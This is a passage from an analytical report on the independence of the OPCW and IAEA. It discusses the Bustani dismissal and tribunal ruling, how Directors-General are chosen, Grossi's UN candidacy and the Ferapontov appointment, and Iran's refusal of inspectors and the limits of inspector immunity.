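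A 2005 Associated Press investigation, published by the Sun Journal, provided stronger evidence. John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, had run the campaign against Bustani. His former deputy Avis Bohlen said the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, but that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". Ralph Earle, another former official in Bolton's bureau, stressed mismanagement and Bustani's "big ego". Both thought recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job, but that he should have consulted Washington. Bolton had said in 2003 that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities.

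Bustani also alleged that Bolton telephoned him in June 2001 "in a menacing tone" and wanted him to overlook some results of OPCW inspections in the United States and hire certain Americans. Bolton did not comment on the 2005 investigation, and the claim rests mainly on Bustani's word.

The two explanations are compatible. Bohlen worked for Bolton and had no obvious reason to invent an account that embarrassed her own side, so American irritation probably became a campaign for dismissal in large part because of Iraq. But several allies had joined the first approach to Brazil, which suggests that the discontent was not limited to the United States. Many states and observers still considered the charges largely unsubstantiated, according to the Acronym Institute's *New OPCW Director-General*. An independent investigation might have settled the matter before the vote.

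### The case before the tribunal

Before the vote, Bustani sent delegates the Legal Adviser's opinion that nobody could remove him mid-term (OPCW, *Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion Presented for Information to the Director-General*, 2002). The adviser also noted that the Conference could have declined to renew Bustani in 2000, and that Bustani's letter of appointment allowed only him to end the contract early.

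In July 2002 Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. Contrary to its own adviser's conclusion, the OPCW argued that he was not a staff member and that the tribunal had no authority over a political decision by the organisation's highest body. It also claimed that a lack of confidence in its head endangered the organisation and was a legitimate reason to end his contract. It said members had renewed his appointment in 2000 only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that they had had a year to look for one.

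The Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. The judges first had to decide whether they could hear the case. The ban on taking outside instructions names the Director-General alongside inspectors and other staff, so they concluded that he too was an international civil servant with the right to take his case to a judge. They also held that ending one person's appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the Conference took it for political reasons.

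The OPCW's rules normally required staff to appeal to an internal body first. Bustani's appeal would have gone to a body set up under his own authority, and his successor would have made the final decision. The judges found this unworkable and let him appeal to them directly.

The tribunal accepted that the special session on the dismissal was properly convened and that the Conference had broad powers. But it found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and had given "extremely vague" reasons. The text that delegates adopted mentioned only a lack of confidence in the Director-General.

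The judges explained that a fixed term helps to protect the head's independence, because the head can expect to stay until a known date even after upsetting a government. If the appointing body could end the term whenever it liked, the head would be exposed to pressure and political changes. The tribunal called such unlimited discretion an "unacceptable violation" of the principles on which international organisations work.

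The judges did not go as far as the Legal Adviser, however, and left open the possibility of removing a head for grave misconduct in exceptional cases. Since this would be a punishment, the accused would need a fair procedure and a chance to mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American charges, but only before the governments that were about to vote on his removal.

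The tribunal set aside the dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani what he would have earned until May 2005, minus anything he had received on leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 for costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and planned to give it to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries.

Bustani did not ask for his post back, so he did not get it. In July 2002 the Conference had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina for a four-year term. Reinstating Bustani would have meant cutting Pfirter's term short as well.

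The United States therefore got the change of leadership it wanted, and the OPCW had to pay for it. The award was also unlikely to deter members from doing the same again. Before the vote, three ambassadors had estimated that ending Bustani's appointment would cost €217,335, and the Conference ended it anyway.

### A staff court and a political decision

The judgment raises a difficult question about who has final authority in an international organisation. According to the Acronym Institute, Mahley told delegates the day after the dismissal that the OPCW's three organs formed a hierarchy, which he explained in business terms. On that view, members should be able to replace a chief executive they no longer trust, and judges who mostly hear disputes about pay and contracts are poorly placed to question that decision.

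*Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, makes the related criticism that the tribunal treated Bustani as far as possible as an ordinary employee. It only occasionally considered that the head of an international organisation also holds a constitutional office with its own responsibilities. This let the tribunal set aside an act of the OPCW's highest political organ without properly confronting the long-running dispute over whether courts may review such acts.

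The judges had a reasonable answer to the first objection. They asked whether the organisation had respected Bustani's contract and given him a fair hearing, which is ordinary work for an employment tribunal. They did not decide whether he was a good manager or whether governments were right to distrust him. The OPCW said he could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead, but these would have depended largely on the cooperation of the organisation that had just dismissed him.

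The criticism in *Casenote* is more persuasive on the remedy. Compensation is a sensible remedy for an employee's lost salary, but it does much less to protect a secretariat's independence when the next head has just seen that someone who angers a large contributor can be removed.

### Eleven candidates in 2025

Members had far more choice when they picked a successor to Fernando Arias of Spain, whose second and last term was due to end in July 2026. In March 2025 the Council approved a timetable with a 16 May deadline for nominations (OPCW, *Road Map for the Process of the Appointment of the Next Director-General*, 2025). Eleven governments, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council, put forward candidates: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Botswana, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Estonia, Ghana, Hungary, Nigeria, Romania, Switzerland and Tunisia.

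All five regional groups met the candidates in June. On 7 July each candidate had 35 minutes before the Council, including time for one question from each group. The OPCW's *Report on the Current Status of the Process of the Appointment* (2025) shows that the Secretariat planned to give candidates the questions three days in advance. The plan was fair to everyone, but it made it harder to see how a candidate would respond to an unexpected challenge.

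The decisive bargaining took place in private. *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, reports that the Council held ten rounds of informal straw polls. Nigeria withdrew its candidate only on 7 October, the day the Council's session opened, as the OPCW's *Withdrawal by the Permanent Representation of the Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2025) records. Three days later the Council agreed by consensus on Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss ambassador to Finland.

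The Conference appointed her on 27 November. She began a four-year term on 25 July 2026 as the first woman in the post.

An open contest lets governments compare candidates, and consensus means the winner does not owe the job to one bloc. But consensus also lets any Council member hold out against a candidate who seems too willing to investigate that member. The straw polls were informal and private, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Dallafior did not sound like a choice made to avoid trouble. *OPCW Names New Director-General* (Kimball, 2026) quotes her statement that investigating all credible allegations of chemical weapons use was "non-negotiable".

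Unanimous support does not guarantee that a Director-General will stay in office, since Bustani had it twice. Dallafior can also still seek a second term, as Bustani could not in 2002, so she may need the support of governments that her staff are investigating. The Conference renewed Arias about eight months before his first term ended, and on the same schedule it would decide on Dallafior in late 2029. A single, longer term would avoid this problem at both the OPCW and the IAEA. However, an ineffective or unfit head would also stay longer, so members would need a fair way to remove one.

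### The missing removal procedure

The OPCW does not appear to have written a removal clause into the Director-General's terms, even after the Conference dismissed Pfirter's predecessor. The *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), adopted three months after the dismissal, on the day of Pfirter's appointment, cover salary, housing and allowances. They let the Director-General resign with six months' notice but contain no clause on removal.

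The tribunal had not yet ruled at that point, but the Conference had more than two decades to take account of the judgment before it hired Dallafior. According to the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), the Conference also used the 2002 terms for her contract, subject to periodic adjustments by the Council that are meant to keep the terms in line with those of other UN heads or OPCW staff.

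Neither the Convention nor these terms specify what counts as grave misconduct by a head, who should investigate it or how many votes a dismissal requires. The judgment offers some guidance, but members accused of acting unfairly would probably not learn whether they had followed it until after the head had left office.

The lack of a written removal procedure did not protect Bustani, whom the Conference dismissed despite the Legal Adviser's opinion. This weakens the argument against adding one, which is that a written procedure could give hostile governments a route to follow and make removal seem more normal.

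A clause based on the judgment would allow a Director-General to be removed only for grave misconduct, after an independent panel had heard the accused and established the facts. It should also require the votes of two-thirds of all members, currently 129 of 193, so that abstentions no longer reduce the number of votes needed for removal.

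## Choosing the head and deputies of the IAEA

The IAEA has never dismissed a Director General, but its members can end a Director General's tenure more quietly by not renewing the appointment. In 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who has led the Agency since 2019, was also running for UN Secretary-General. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto his candidacy, and his staff at the Agency deal with all five governments.

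### The rule and its incentives

Under Article VII of the Statute, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. In a contested race, the Board's 35 members vote by secret ballot, and the winner needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 35 vote for or against a candidate, 24 votes are needed, so it takes at least 12 states to block one. In practice, the Conference has accepted the Board's choice.

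Because the Statute does not limit renewals, some heads have served for a long time. Sigvard Eklund of Sweden led the Agency for 20 years from 1961, and Hans Blix for the next 16. Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt served 12 years. Yukiya Amano of Japan was in his third term when he died in July 2019.

A head who can be reappointed without limit always has the next appointment to consider. Allowing only one renewal, as the OPCW does, confines this problem to the first term. A single long term removes it. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, for example, serves nine years and cannot stand again. But short, renewable terms let members drop a poor manager without accusing anyone of misconduct.

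None of these rules affects what a head wants to do after leaving office. Someone who cannot be reappointed may have more reason to look for another job, and the same governments often control who gets the best ones. Still, a single term of six to eight years looks like the best of the three for an inspectorate, since it at least removes the pressure that arises inside the organisation.

It is harder to say how strong that pressure is in practice, since the IAEA head who contradicted the United States most publicly was still reappointed.

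### ElBaradei's third term

ElBaradei angered the Bush administration before the 2003 invasion of Iraq by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. American officials later thought him too soft on Iran. His second term was due to end in late 2005, and the administration opposed a third. John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani, was one of the main advocates of replacing ElBaradei.

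The United States officially argued that heads of UN organisations should serve no more than two terms, a principle favoured by the Geneva Group of large contributors. The principle is reasonable, but the United States had accepted four terms for Blix.

In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted telephone calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for grounds to oust him. Officials who had read the transcripts said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some thought they showed him helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw ordinary telephone diplomacy. If the report, which relied on unnamed officials, was right, a member state was using its intelligence services to influence who would lead the inspectors, and no safeguard in the Statute would have stopped it.

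The campaign failed because it lacked a rival candidate and allies. The *Post* named Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, as a possible challenger, but he did not stand, and nobody else had come forward when nominations closed at the end of 2004. ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, in Washington on 9 June 2005. The United States then dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him by consensus on 13 June. In October he and the Agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

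Under the voting rules, the United States had an easier task than at the OPCW three years earlier. Removing Bustani had required two-thirds of the votes cast, whereas 12 votes on the Board could have blocked ElBaradei's reappointment. But many governments now thought that he had been right about Iraq and the United States wrong. His reputation among the other members protected him better than any rule did, and a less famous head could not have counted on that protection.

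### The ballots of 2009 and the American cable

When ElBaradei decided to leave, the Board split largely between industrialised and developing countries. Most Western governments supported Amano, then Japan's ambassador in Vienna, while many developing countries preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. In March 2009 Amano led through several ballots but fell just short of the required two-thirds majority, and the Board reopened nominations.

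Five candidates took part in the second contest. On 2 July, after further ballots, Amano won by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. The abstention was decisive because he would have needed 24 votes if all 35 members had voted for or against.

A close race leaves the winner with obligations to supporters, or at least knowing who they were. In October 2009, before Yukiya Amano took office as head of the IAEA, American diplomats in Vienna reported his assurance that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran, although he would need to make concessions to developing countries. In an earlier cable, they described the months before he took over as a chance to "shape Amano's thinking". WikiLeaks obtained the cables, and the *Guardian* published them in 2010.

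The cables are American summaries of private conversations. Diplomats like to report success to their ministries, and a newly elected official has reasons to be agreeable to the largest contributor. The cables are therefore good evidence that the United States sought influence over Amano and believed it had some, but weaker evidence of what he did in office. In 2011 he published a detailed report on Iran's suspected past weapons work, which the United States welcomed. But he also kept reporting that Iran was carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, including after President Trump denounced and left it.

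The mention of senior appointments deserves more attention than it got at the time. A Director General's ordinary powers include choosing a deputy whom one government prefers, and no one has to explain the choice, whereas many inspectors would almost certainly notice an invented finding about uranium.

### Grossi's election

After Amano died in 2019, the Board had to find a successor quickly. Four people stood: Grossi, Amano's former chief of cabinet and Argentina's ambassador in Vienna; Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting Director General; Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, who headed the CTBTO; and Marta Žiaková, Slovakia's nuclear regulator. Grossi beat Feruta by 24 votes to 10 in the final ballot in late October. Press reports described him as the American favourite, although the secret ballot makes that hard to confirm. He took office in December and won a second term unopposed in 2023.

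Feruta and Zerbo were each running a verification body while seeking governments' support to lead the IAEA. Their candidacies caused little controversy, perhaps because the race lasted only about three months. Grossi's campaign for the UN post, by contrast, has lasted more than a year.

### Running for the UN from Vienna

Argentina nominated Grossi for Secretary-General on 26 November 2025. The day before, the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council had opened the contest with a joint letter. It repeated a request from the Assembly's resolution 79/327 that candidates holding posts in the UN system consider suspending their work to avoid conflicts of interest. According to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss*, Grossi pointed out that the text required him only to consider suspending his work. He had done so, and had told the Board that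 the nature of his responsibilities meant he must stay.

He read the text correctly. Sam Daws, a former UN official, also told PassBlue that the IAEA is further from the core of the UN than the UN's funds and programmes are, but he later clarified that the request probably did apply to Grossi. Another candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, announced in March 2026 that she would step aside as head of the UN's trade and development body.

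The joint letter did not specify the conflicts of interest. One is that a candidate who heads an agency meets presidents and foreign ministers as part of the job, which is unfair to rivals who must pay for their own travel. Grossi declared that he would finance his campaign himself. Candidates had to make this declaration when they were nominated but did not have to update it.

A Director General who wants to become UN Secretary-General has a conflict of interest that bears on verification. A candidate for Secretary-General needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. On the IAEA Board, each of these five countries has one vote, like every other member, so the Director General's ambition gives them leverage that the IAEA Statute does not.

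A former senior UN official, speaking anonymously, described to PassBlue how Grossi's candidacy might expose him to pressure. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and the IAEA monitors its safety. If something new went wrong there and Grossi wanted to speak out, Russia could tell him to back off. The official thought an acting head who was not a candidate could resist more firmly, but called the concern speculative and acknowledged that Grossi had been rather firm with the Russians in the past. Jean Krasno, who chaired a campaign for a woman Secretary-General, saw a similar dilemma with the United States. Grossi risked losing American support if he did not back the US war against Iran, and the support of many other states if he did.

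Daws considered Grossi a neutral and steady civil servant, and nobody PassBlue quoted identified a decision he had changed to win votes. But outsiders would rarely be able to identify one, because a head who softens a statement during drafting leaves no trace. A tough line against a permanent member does not prove independence either, since the head may have given up on its vote.

### A Russian regulator as deputy

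A proposed appointment in November 2026 gave a concrete example of this concern. A deputy director general heads each of the IAEA's six departments. Mikhail Chudakov, a Russian who had led the Department of Nuclear Energy since 2015, was suspended that September over a pseudonymous book containing derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities. On 16 November, Grossi sent Board members a note proposing to replace him with Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear regulator Rostekhnadzor.

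The Director General has the authority to appoint staff, and Grossi offered the Board only an informal briefing, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). Ukraine unsuccessfully challenged the choice of Ferapontov at the Board's meeting that week. On 21 November a Russian diplomat in Vienna said the appointment had gone through. Ferapontov was expected to arrive in early 2027.

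Ukraine had sanctioned him in February 2023 for his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. His agency has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors (Digges, 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). He visited the occupied plant in April 2024.

The critics did not all make the same argument:

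- **Ukraine** said that its complaint was about Ferapontov's conduct and not his citizenship. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kyiv slams IAEA chief’s plan to name Russian regulator* (2026) also reports the foreign ministry's reminder that the IAEA's own Board and General Conference had repeatedly told Russia to return the plant. A joint statement by the foreign and energy ministries, quoted by Powers (2026), in *Ukraine condemns decision to hand world nuclear body lead role*, called the appointment "a fundamental contradiction of the Agency's mandate".
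- **The European Union** regretted the decision. Its spokesman described Russia's participation in international forums as part of an effort to normalise its standing.
- **Greenpeace** wrote to Grossi on 17 November, urging him to drop the plan and citing the visit to the plant. It had earlier called for Chudakov's suspension because of his long career at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

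Grossi defended the choice on technical grounds, telling reporters that Ferapontov was a well-known expert in nuclear safety and security and that "when I appoint somebody, I'm not appointing a country". In a BBC interview, he called the appointment an ordinary staffing matter and said another Russian had held the post before without public outcry, according to Kommersant's *Гросси ответил на критику после назначения россиянина на пост замглавы в МАГАТЭ* (2026).

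The remark about public outcry is wrong, given Greenpeace's campaign against Chudakov. The claim to expertise is stronger, since Ferapontov had worked in nuclear regulation since 2003 and been deputy head of the regulator since 2008, although Kommersant notes that he came to the field from senior jobs at two insurance companies. Grossi also said that international civil servants must act independently of their governments, which is the principle behind the instruction ban. If nationality alone disqualified people, as the EU's objection comes close to implying, the IAEA could not recruit from all its members.

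This defence does not answer Ukraine's objection. The ban governs what Ferapontov does after he joins the staff, but he has already spent years as a senior official of an agency that claimed authority over a plant whose status and safety the IAEA has to deal with. A national regulator from any country would have a conflict of interest over a site that his own agency had licensed. The immediate risk to verification is modest because Ferapontov will not direct inspectors, who belong to the separate Department of Safeguards. A written undertaking to keep him away from everything to do with Zaporizhzhia would have dealt with part of the remaining risk.

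### Was there a bargain?

Custom is a simpler explanation for the appointment than a deal, which Digges mentions as speculation and for which there is no public evidence. Vesti's *Замглавы Ростехнадзора Ферапонтов назначен заместителем гендиректора МАГАТЭ* reports that Roman Ustinov, the Russian diplomat who confirmed the appointment, said every head of the nuclear energy department since the Agency's foundation had been Soviet or Russian. The claim is certainly true of Chudakov's two predecessors, Alexander Bychkov and Yury Sokolov. Grossi's note of 16 November also proposed an American to lead the Department of Management, which Americans have led for years. He might have sent the Board much the same note even if he had no plans to become UN Secretary-General.

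The Security Council's voting does not settle the question either. Members hold straw polls in which they "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate, or express no opinion. Permanent members use ballots of a different colour, so candidates learn how many potential vetoes they face but not whose they are. Goldberg (2026), in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*, counted Grossi among three real contenders before the ninth poll on 20 November. The tenth, on 30 November, went as follows:

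| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) notes that these figures were leaked. By this count, Grossi needs two more votes, and three permanent members must change their minds. Russia may be one of them. Even if its vote were known, it would be poor evidence, since Russia could have supported or opposed him for many reasons unrelated to a deputy's post.

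By 4 December the Council had not agreed on a successor to António Guterres, who was due to leave on 31 December. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that most diplomats were concentrating on Grynspan and Nusseibeh. The US ambassador, who after the ninth poll had urged candidates without enough support to step aside, now spoke of contingency plans. Some diplomats thought a caretaker might take over while the Council looked for new candidates.

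Grossi's prospects of becoming UN Secretary-General are therefore poor, but he has not lost. His second term as head of the IAEA runs until December 2027, and if his UN bid fails he can ask the Board for a third. He could then face two sets of voters in quick succession, with the five permanent members of the Security Council prominent in both.

His candidacy has already made this appointment harder to defend. From outside, a routine appointment would look the same as a favour to a permanent member, so he cannot easily prove that this one was routine. He could have asked someone without a stake in the UN race to choose. He could also have left the department under an acting head until the race was over. Ferapontov was not due before 2027, so the Agency would have lost little by waiting.

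### Posts held by custom

Across the UN, countries commonly have customary claims to particular senior posts. French nationals have run peacekeeping since 1997. For nearly all of the past two decades, Americans have run political affairs, Britons have run humanitarian affairs, and Chinese nationals have run economic and social affairs. In 1992 the General Assembly decided that, as a general rule, no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior UN post, but Secretaries-General have repeatedly ignored this.

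*Who Runs the International System?* (2019), by Paul Novosad and Eric Werker, compares each country's share of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat over 60 years with that country's characteristics. Small, rich democracies, especially the Nordic countries, were the most overrepresented. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all helped to predict which countries won posts, even after adjustment for differences in the supply of qualified people. Countries' shares changed slowly.

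The study covers the UN Secretariat, not the IAEA, and it measures who holds posts rather than how they act in them. An official from Norway, for example, may never favour Norway. But the findings make it hard to believe that senior appointments depend on merit alone. The slow change also fits the way particular posts pass from one compatriot to the next.

The custom of giving large states deputy posts has some advantages for a verification body. A large state that always has a deputy there has more reason to pay its dues and to accept findings it dislikes. The IAEA also appears to have exempted its most sensitive department, Safeguards, whose heads from 1999 into the 2020s came from Belgium, Finland and Italy, none of which has nuclear weapons. But the custom gives a government partial control over who fills its post. The Director General can reject a particular name, but may end up choosing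 among people whom that government is willing to put forward. A deputy who owes the job to a ministry at home is in much the same position as an UNSCOM inspector on loan from a government.

### Possible remedies

**Cooling-off periods** would bar a head from certain jobs for some time after leaving. The UN has had a weak version since 1946, when the General Assembly recommended that governments not offer a retiring Secretary-General a post in which confidential knowledge might embarrass other states. It covers only government jobs, so it would not have applied to Grossi's move even if it had covered the IAEA. A two-year bar on elected posts in other international bodies would have applied, but it would also have kept an experienced candidate out of the UN race unless he left Vienna by the end of 2024. That loss seems acceptable for jobs that a single inspected state can veto, but not for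 every later appointment. Former heads can be useful elsewhere, as Blix was when he took over UNMOVIC in 2000 after leaving the IAEA in 1997. Enforcement would be difficult, because the IAEA has little power over someone who has left and cannot bind the Security Council.

**Leave during a candidacy** is more practical. The Board could write it into the Director General's contract, so that leave begins on nomination and does not depend on the candidate's own judgement. Grossi's objection that his work was too important to hand over has some merit, since he would have been absent for more than a year, during a war in Iran and repeated power cuts at Zaporizhzhia. But an agency that cannot function without one person has a problem whether or not that person runs for office. The acting head would have to promise not to seek either the Director General's job or the one the candidate is running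 for, since Feruta ran for Director General in 2019 while acting in the post. Leave is only a partial solution if the candidate can return after losing, because staff will know that the candidate may soon control their contracts again. Requiring resignation on nomination would avoid this problem, but it would deter good candidates.

**Open competition for deputies** would be the most effective way to address posts held by custom. The Agency could advertise each vacancy, have a panel without serving diplomats draw up a shortlist, and publish the reasons for the final choice. It could also adopt the UN General Assembly's rule against appointing successive people of the same nationality to a post but, unlike the UN, allow exceptions only by a recorded Board vote. Russia and the United States would both lose something under such a rule, so neither has much reason to propose it. A Director General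 who is running for another office could take a smaller step without anyone else's consent by leaving the choice of deputies to that panel until the race is over.

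## IAEA inspectors in Iran: refusal, immunity and accusations of spying

IAEA inspectors can work in a country only if its government lets them in. Under the agency's safeguards agreements, governments approve inspectors by name and can withdraw approval at any time. In 2023 Iran used this right to remove some of the agency's best specialists in uranium enrichment. Since June 2025 it has kept all inspectors away from its most important nuclear sites.

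### The right to refuse an inspector

Most states that have renounced nuclear weapons have an IAEA agreement that follows a model text from the early 1970s, known as INFCIRC/153. Under this model, the Director General proposes a named inspector and the state has 30 days to reply. The inspector cannot work there until the state accepts. The state can also object "at any other time after a designation has been made", and the IAEA must then propose someone else.

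The only check on refusals is political. If a state's repeated refusals of inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action". The model text does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate.

Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends every member a list of its proposed inspectors, with their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Everyone on the list counts as accepted unless a member refuses them in writing within 30 days of acknowledging it.

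OPCW member states can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, that state cannot remove anyone from the team. If refusals hamper the OPCW's work, the Director-General can refer them to the Executive Council.

The OPCW's rules are better in a crisis, because a government cannot remove an inspector just before a visit, but they offer less protection against a patient government. Neither system requires a good reason for an objection, so a state could use either to remove the same few experts.

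### The withdrawals of September 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its approval of several inspectors. The agency did not publish the number, but a diplomat quoted in VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023) said there were eight, all of them French or German. Dawn (2023) reported that the team already had no American or British members.

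In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Iran still accepted more than 100 inspectors, but the eight it removed knew enrichment technology, which uses linked centrifuges, called cascades, to raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to the diplomats, only one enrichment expert remained on the team, and the agency probably had fewer than five others with the right knowledge. Few countries have such experts, and those that do are reluctant to let them go.

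In January 2023, an inspector noticed a subtle, unreported change to an Iranian cascade that someone with less experience might have missed. The change had caused a spike in enrichment to 83.7 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The agency later found that information from Iran was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation of the particles enriched to that level. Numerous diplomats said that Iran withdrew its approval of the inspector, a Russian, later that year, shortly before it did the same to the others.

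Iran defended the September withdrawals as lawful and deserved. Its foreign ministry called them retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors". He later stressed that Iran had accepted 120 inspectors, Iran International reported.

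Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement permitted the withdrawals. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), he objected to Iran's reason for them, calling it "extreme and unjustified" to punish inspectors for statements by their home governments. He was right, because the instruction ban forbids a French inspector to take orders from the French government, so it makes little sense to hold her responsible for what French diplomats say. He was less convincing when he called the withdrawals "unprecedented", because Iran had barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it.

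The formal remedy, taking refusals to the Board, achieved little. It requires that the refusals impede inspections, and in October 2023 Grossi wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked doing so. Eslami answered that the claim had no legal basis, although he was "exploring possibilities" to address the request. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, according to the IAEA (2024). That November Iran agreed only to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors.

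The rule on repeated refusals fits this case badly because the damage depended on which inspectors Iran refused, not how many. A state that accepts 120 inspectors and rejects eight can plausibly deny that it is impeding inspections, but if it chooses the eight carefully, it can limit what the secretariat can find without pressuring any inspector.

A better rule would require each state to accept a minimum number of inspectors in every necessary field. Iran could then have refused one enrichment expert only if enough others remained. I would otherwise keep the right of refusal, because the UNSCOM affair showed that governments can have good reason to suspect an inspector, and because a government that can send an inspector home has less reason to arrest her.

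### What immunity covers

Inspectors depend on immunity once they are in a country. The IAEA's rules are in a 1959 agreement on its privileges and immunities (INFCIRC/9). The OPCW's rules are in Part II of the Verification Annex, which draws on the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention accordingly describes inspectors as having the privileges and immunities of diplomatic agents.

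| | IAEA (INFCIRC/9) | OPCW (Verification Annex, Part II) |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | No arrest, detention or seizure of personal baggage, and no legal process over official words and acts | A diplomat's protection from arrest and from criminal and most civil cases, extending to living quarters and offices |
| Papers | Authorities may not search or seize inspectors' papers or the agency's documents | The same protection for papers, correspondence and records |
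| Samples and equipment | No separate rule, but a general ban on searching or confiscating agency property | Explicit protection for samples and approved equipment, subject to the Convention's other rules |
| Communications | No censorship, and a right to use codes, couriers and sealed bags | A right to use codes when contacting the Secretariat |
| Duration | During inspections and related travel, and permanently for official words and acts | From arrival to departure, and permanently for official acts |
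| Who may waive it | The agency, which must do so if immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm its interests | The Director-General, expressly, if immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the Convention's implementation |

The two texts differ most on samples. IAEA inspectors now wipe surfaces with cloths to collect particles of uranium, a method that came into routine use decades after 1959. To protect these samples, the agency has to rely on the general protection of its property, which also covers property in its custody. The chemical weapons treaty names samples explicitly, because a government that could seize them could destroy the main evidence against it.

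OPCW equipment is protected, but the host state may check it at the point of entry, with the inspectors present, and exclude items that lack the right documents. This limit is sensible because an inspector could otherwise bring in a listening device with the sampling kit.

Immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, so neither an inspector nor her home government can waive it. Inspectors must still respect local law. A state that suspects abuse can raise it with the organisation, ask it to waive immunity or refuse the inspector's next visit. But the state may not prosecute her for espionage over notes she took as part of an inspection, even years later.

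### When a state ignores immunity

On 28 October 2019 an alarm went off as guards screened an IAEA inspector at the entrance to Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said it had detected traces of explosive nitrates. It denied her entry, cancelled her accreditation and, according to diplomats, took her travel documents and briefly prevented her from leaving the country. The agency disputed Iran's account and told a special Board meeting in November that it was unacceptable to stop an inspector from leaving. Western governments protested, but Iran faced no formal penalty.

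Iran had a reasonable case for turning the inspector away, since guards may screen visitors and a state can withdraw its approval of an inspector at any time. But it had no reasonable case for stopping her from leaving, because immunity from detention would give inspectors little protection if an alarm at a gate could suspend it.

Stronger pressure worked in Iraq in September 1991. Inspectors in Baghdad found documents about the nuclear weapons programme, but Iraqi officials took them back. When the team refused to surrender another set the next day, Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a car park for four days. The Security Council demanded their release, and Iraq let them leave with the papers after they agreed to a joint inventory. Few other governments have been in Iraq's position, having recently lost a war that the Council had authorised and with reason to fear more force.

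Going to court takes much longer. An immunity dispute between the IAEA and a state can go to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion that both sides must accept as decisive, although some states rejected that clause when they joined the 1959 agreement. The UN used a similar procedure after companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, one of its human rights experts, for defamation in Malaysia over a magazine interview.

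The UN Secretary-General had certified that Cumaraswamy spoke in his official capacity, but Malaysian courts allowed the case to continue. In April 1999 the International Court of Justice concluded that Malaysia should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding, and that the courts should have decided the question of immunity first. By then the earliest lawsuit was more than two years old. Such a ruling can protect an inspector from later prosecution, but it would come too late to get her into a nuclear plant before someone moves the evidence.

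### War and the suspension of cooperation

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The Board relied on a report by Grossi about undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The fighting ended on 24 June.

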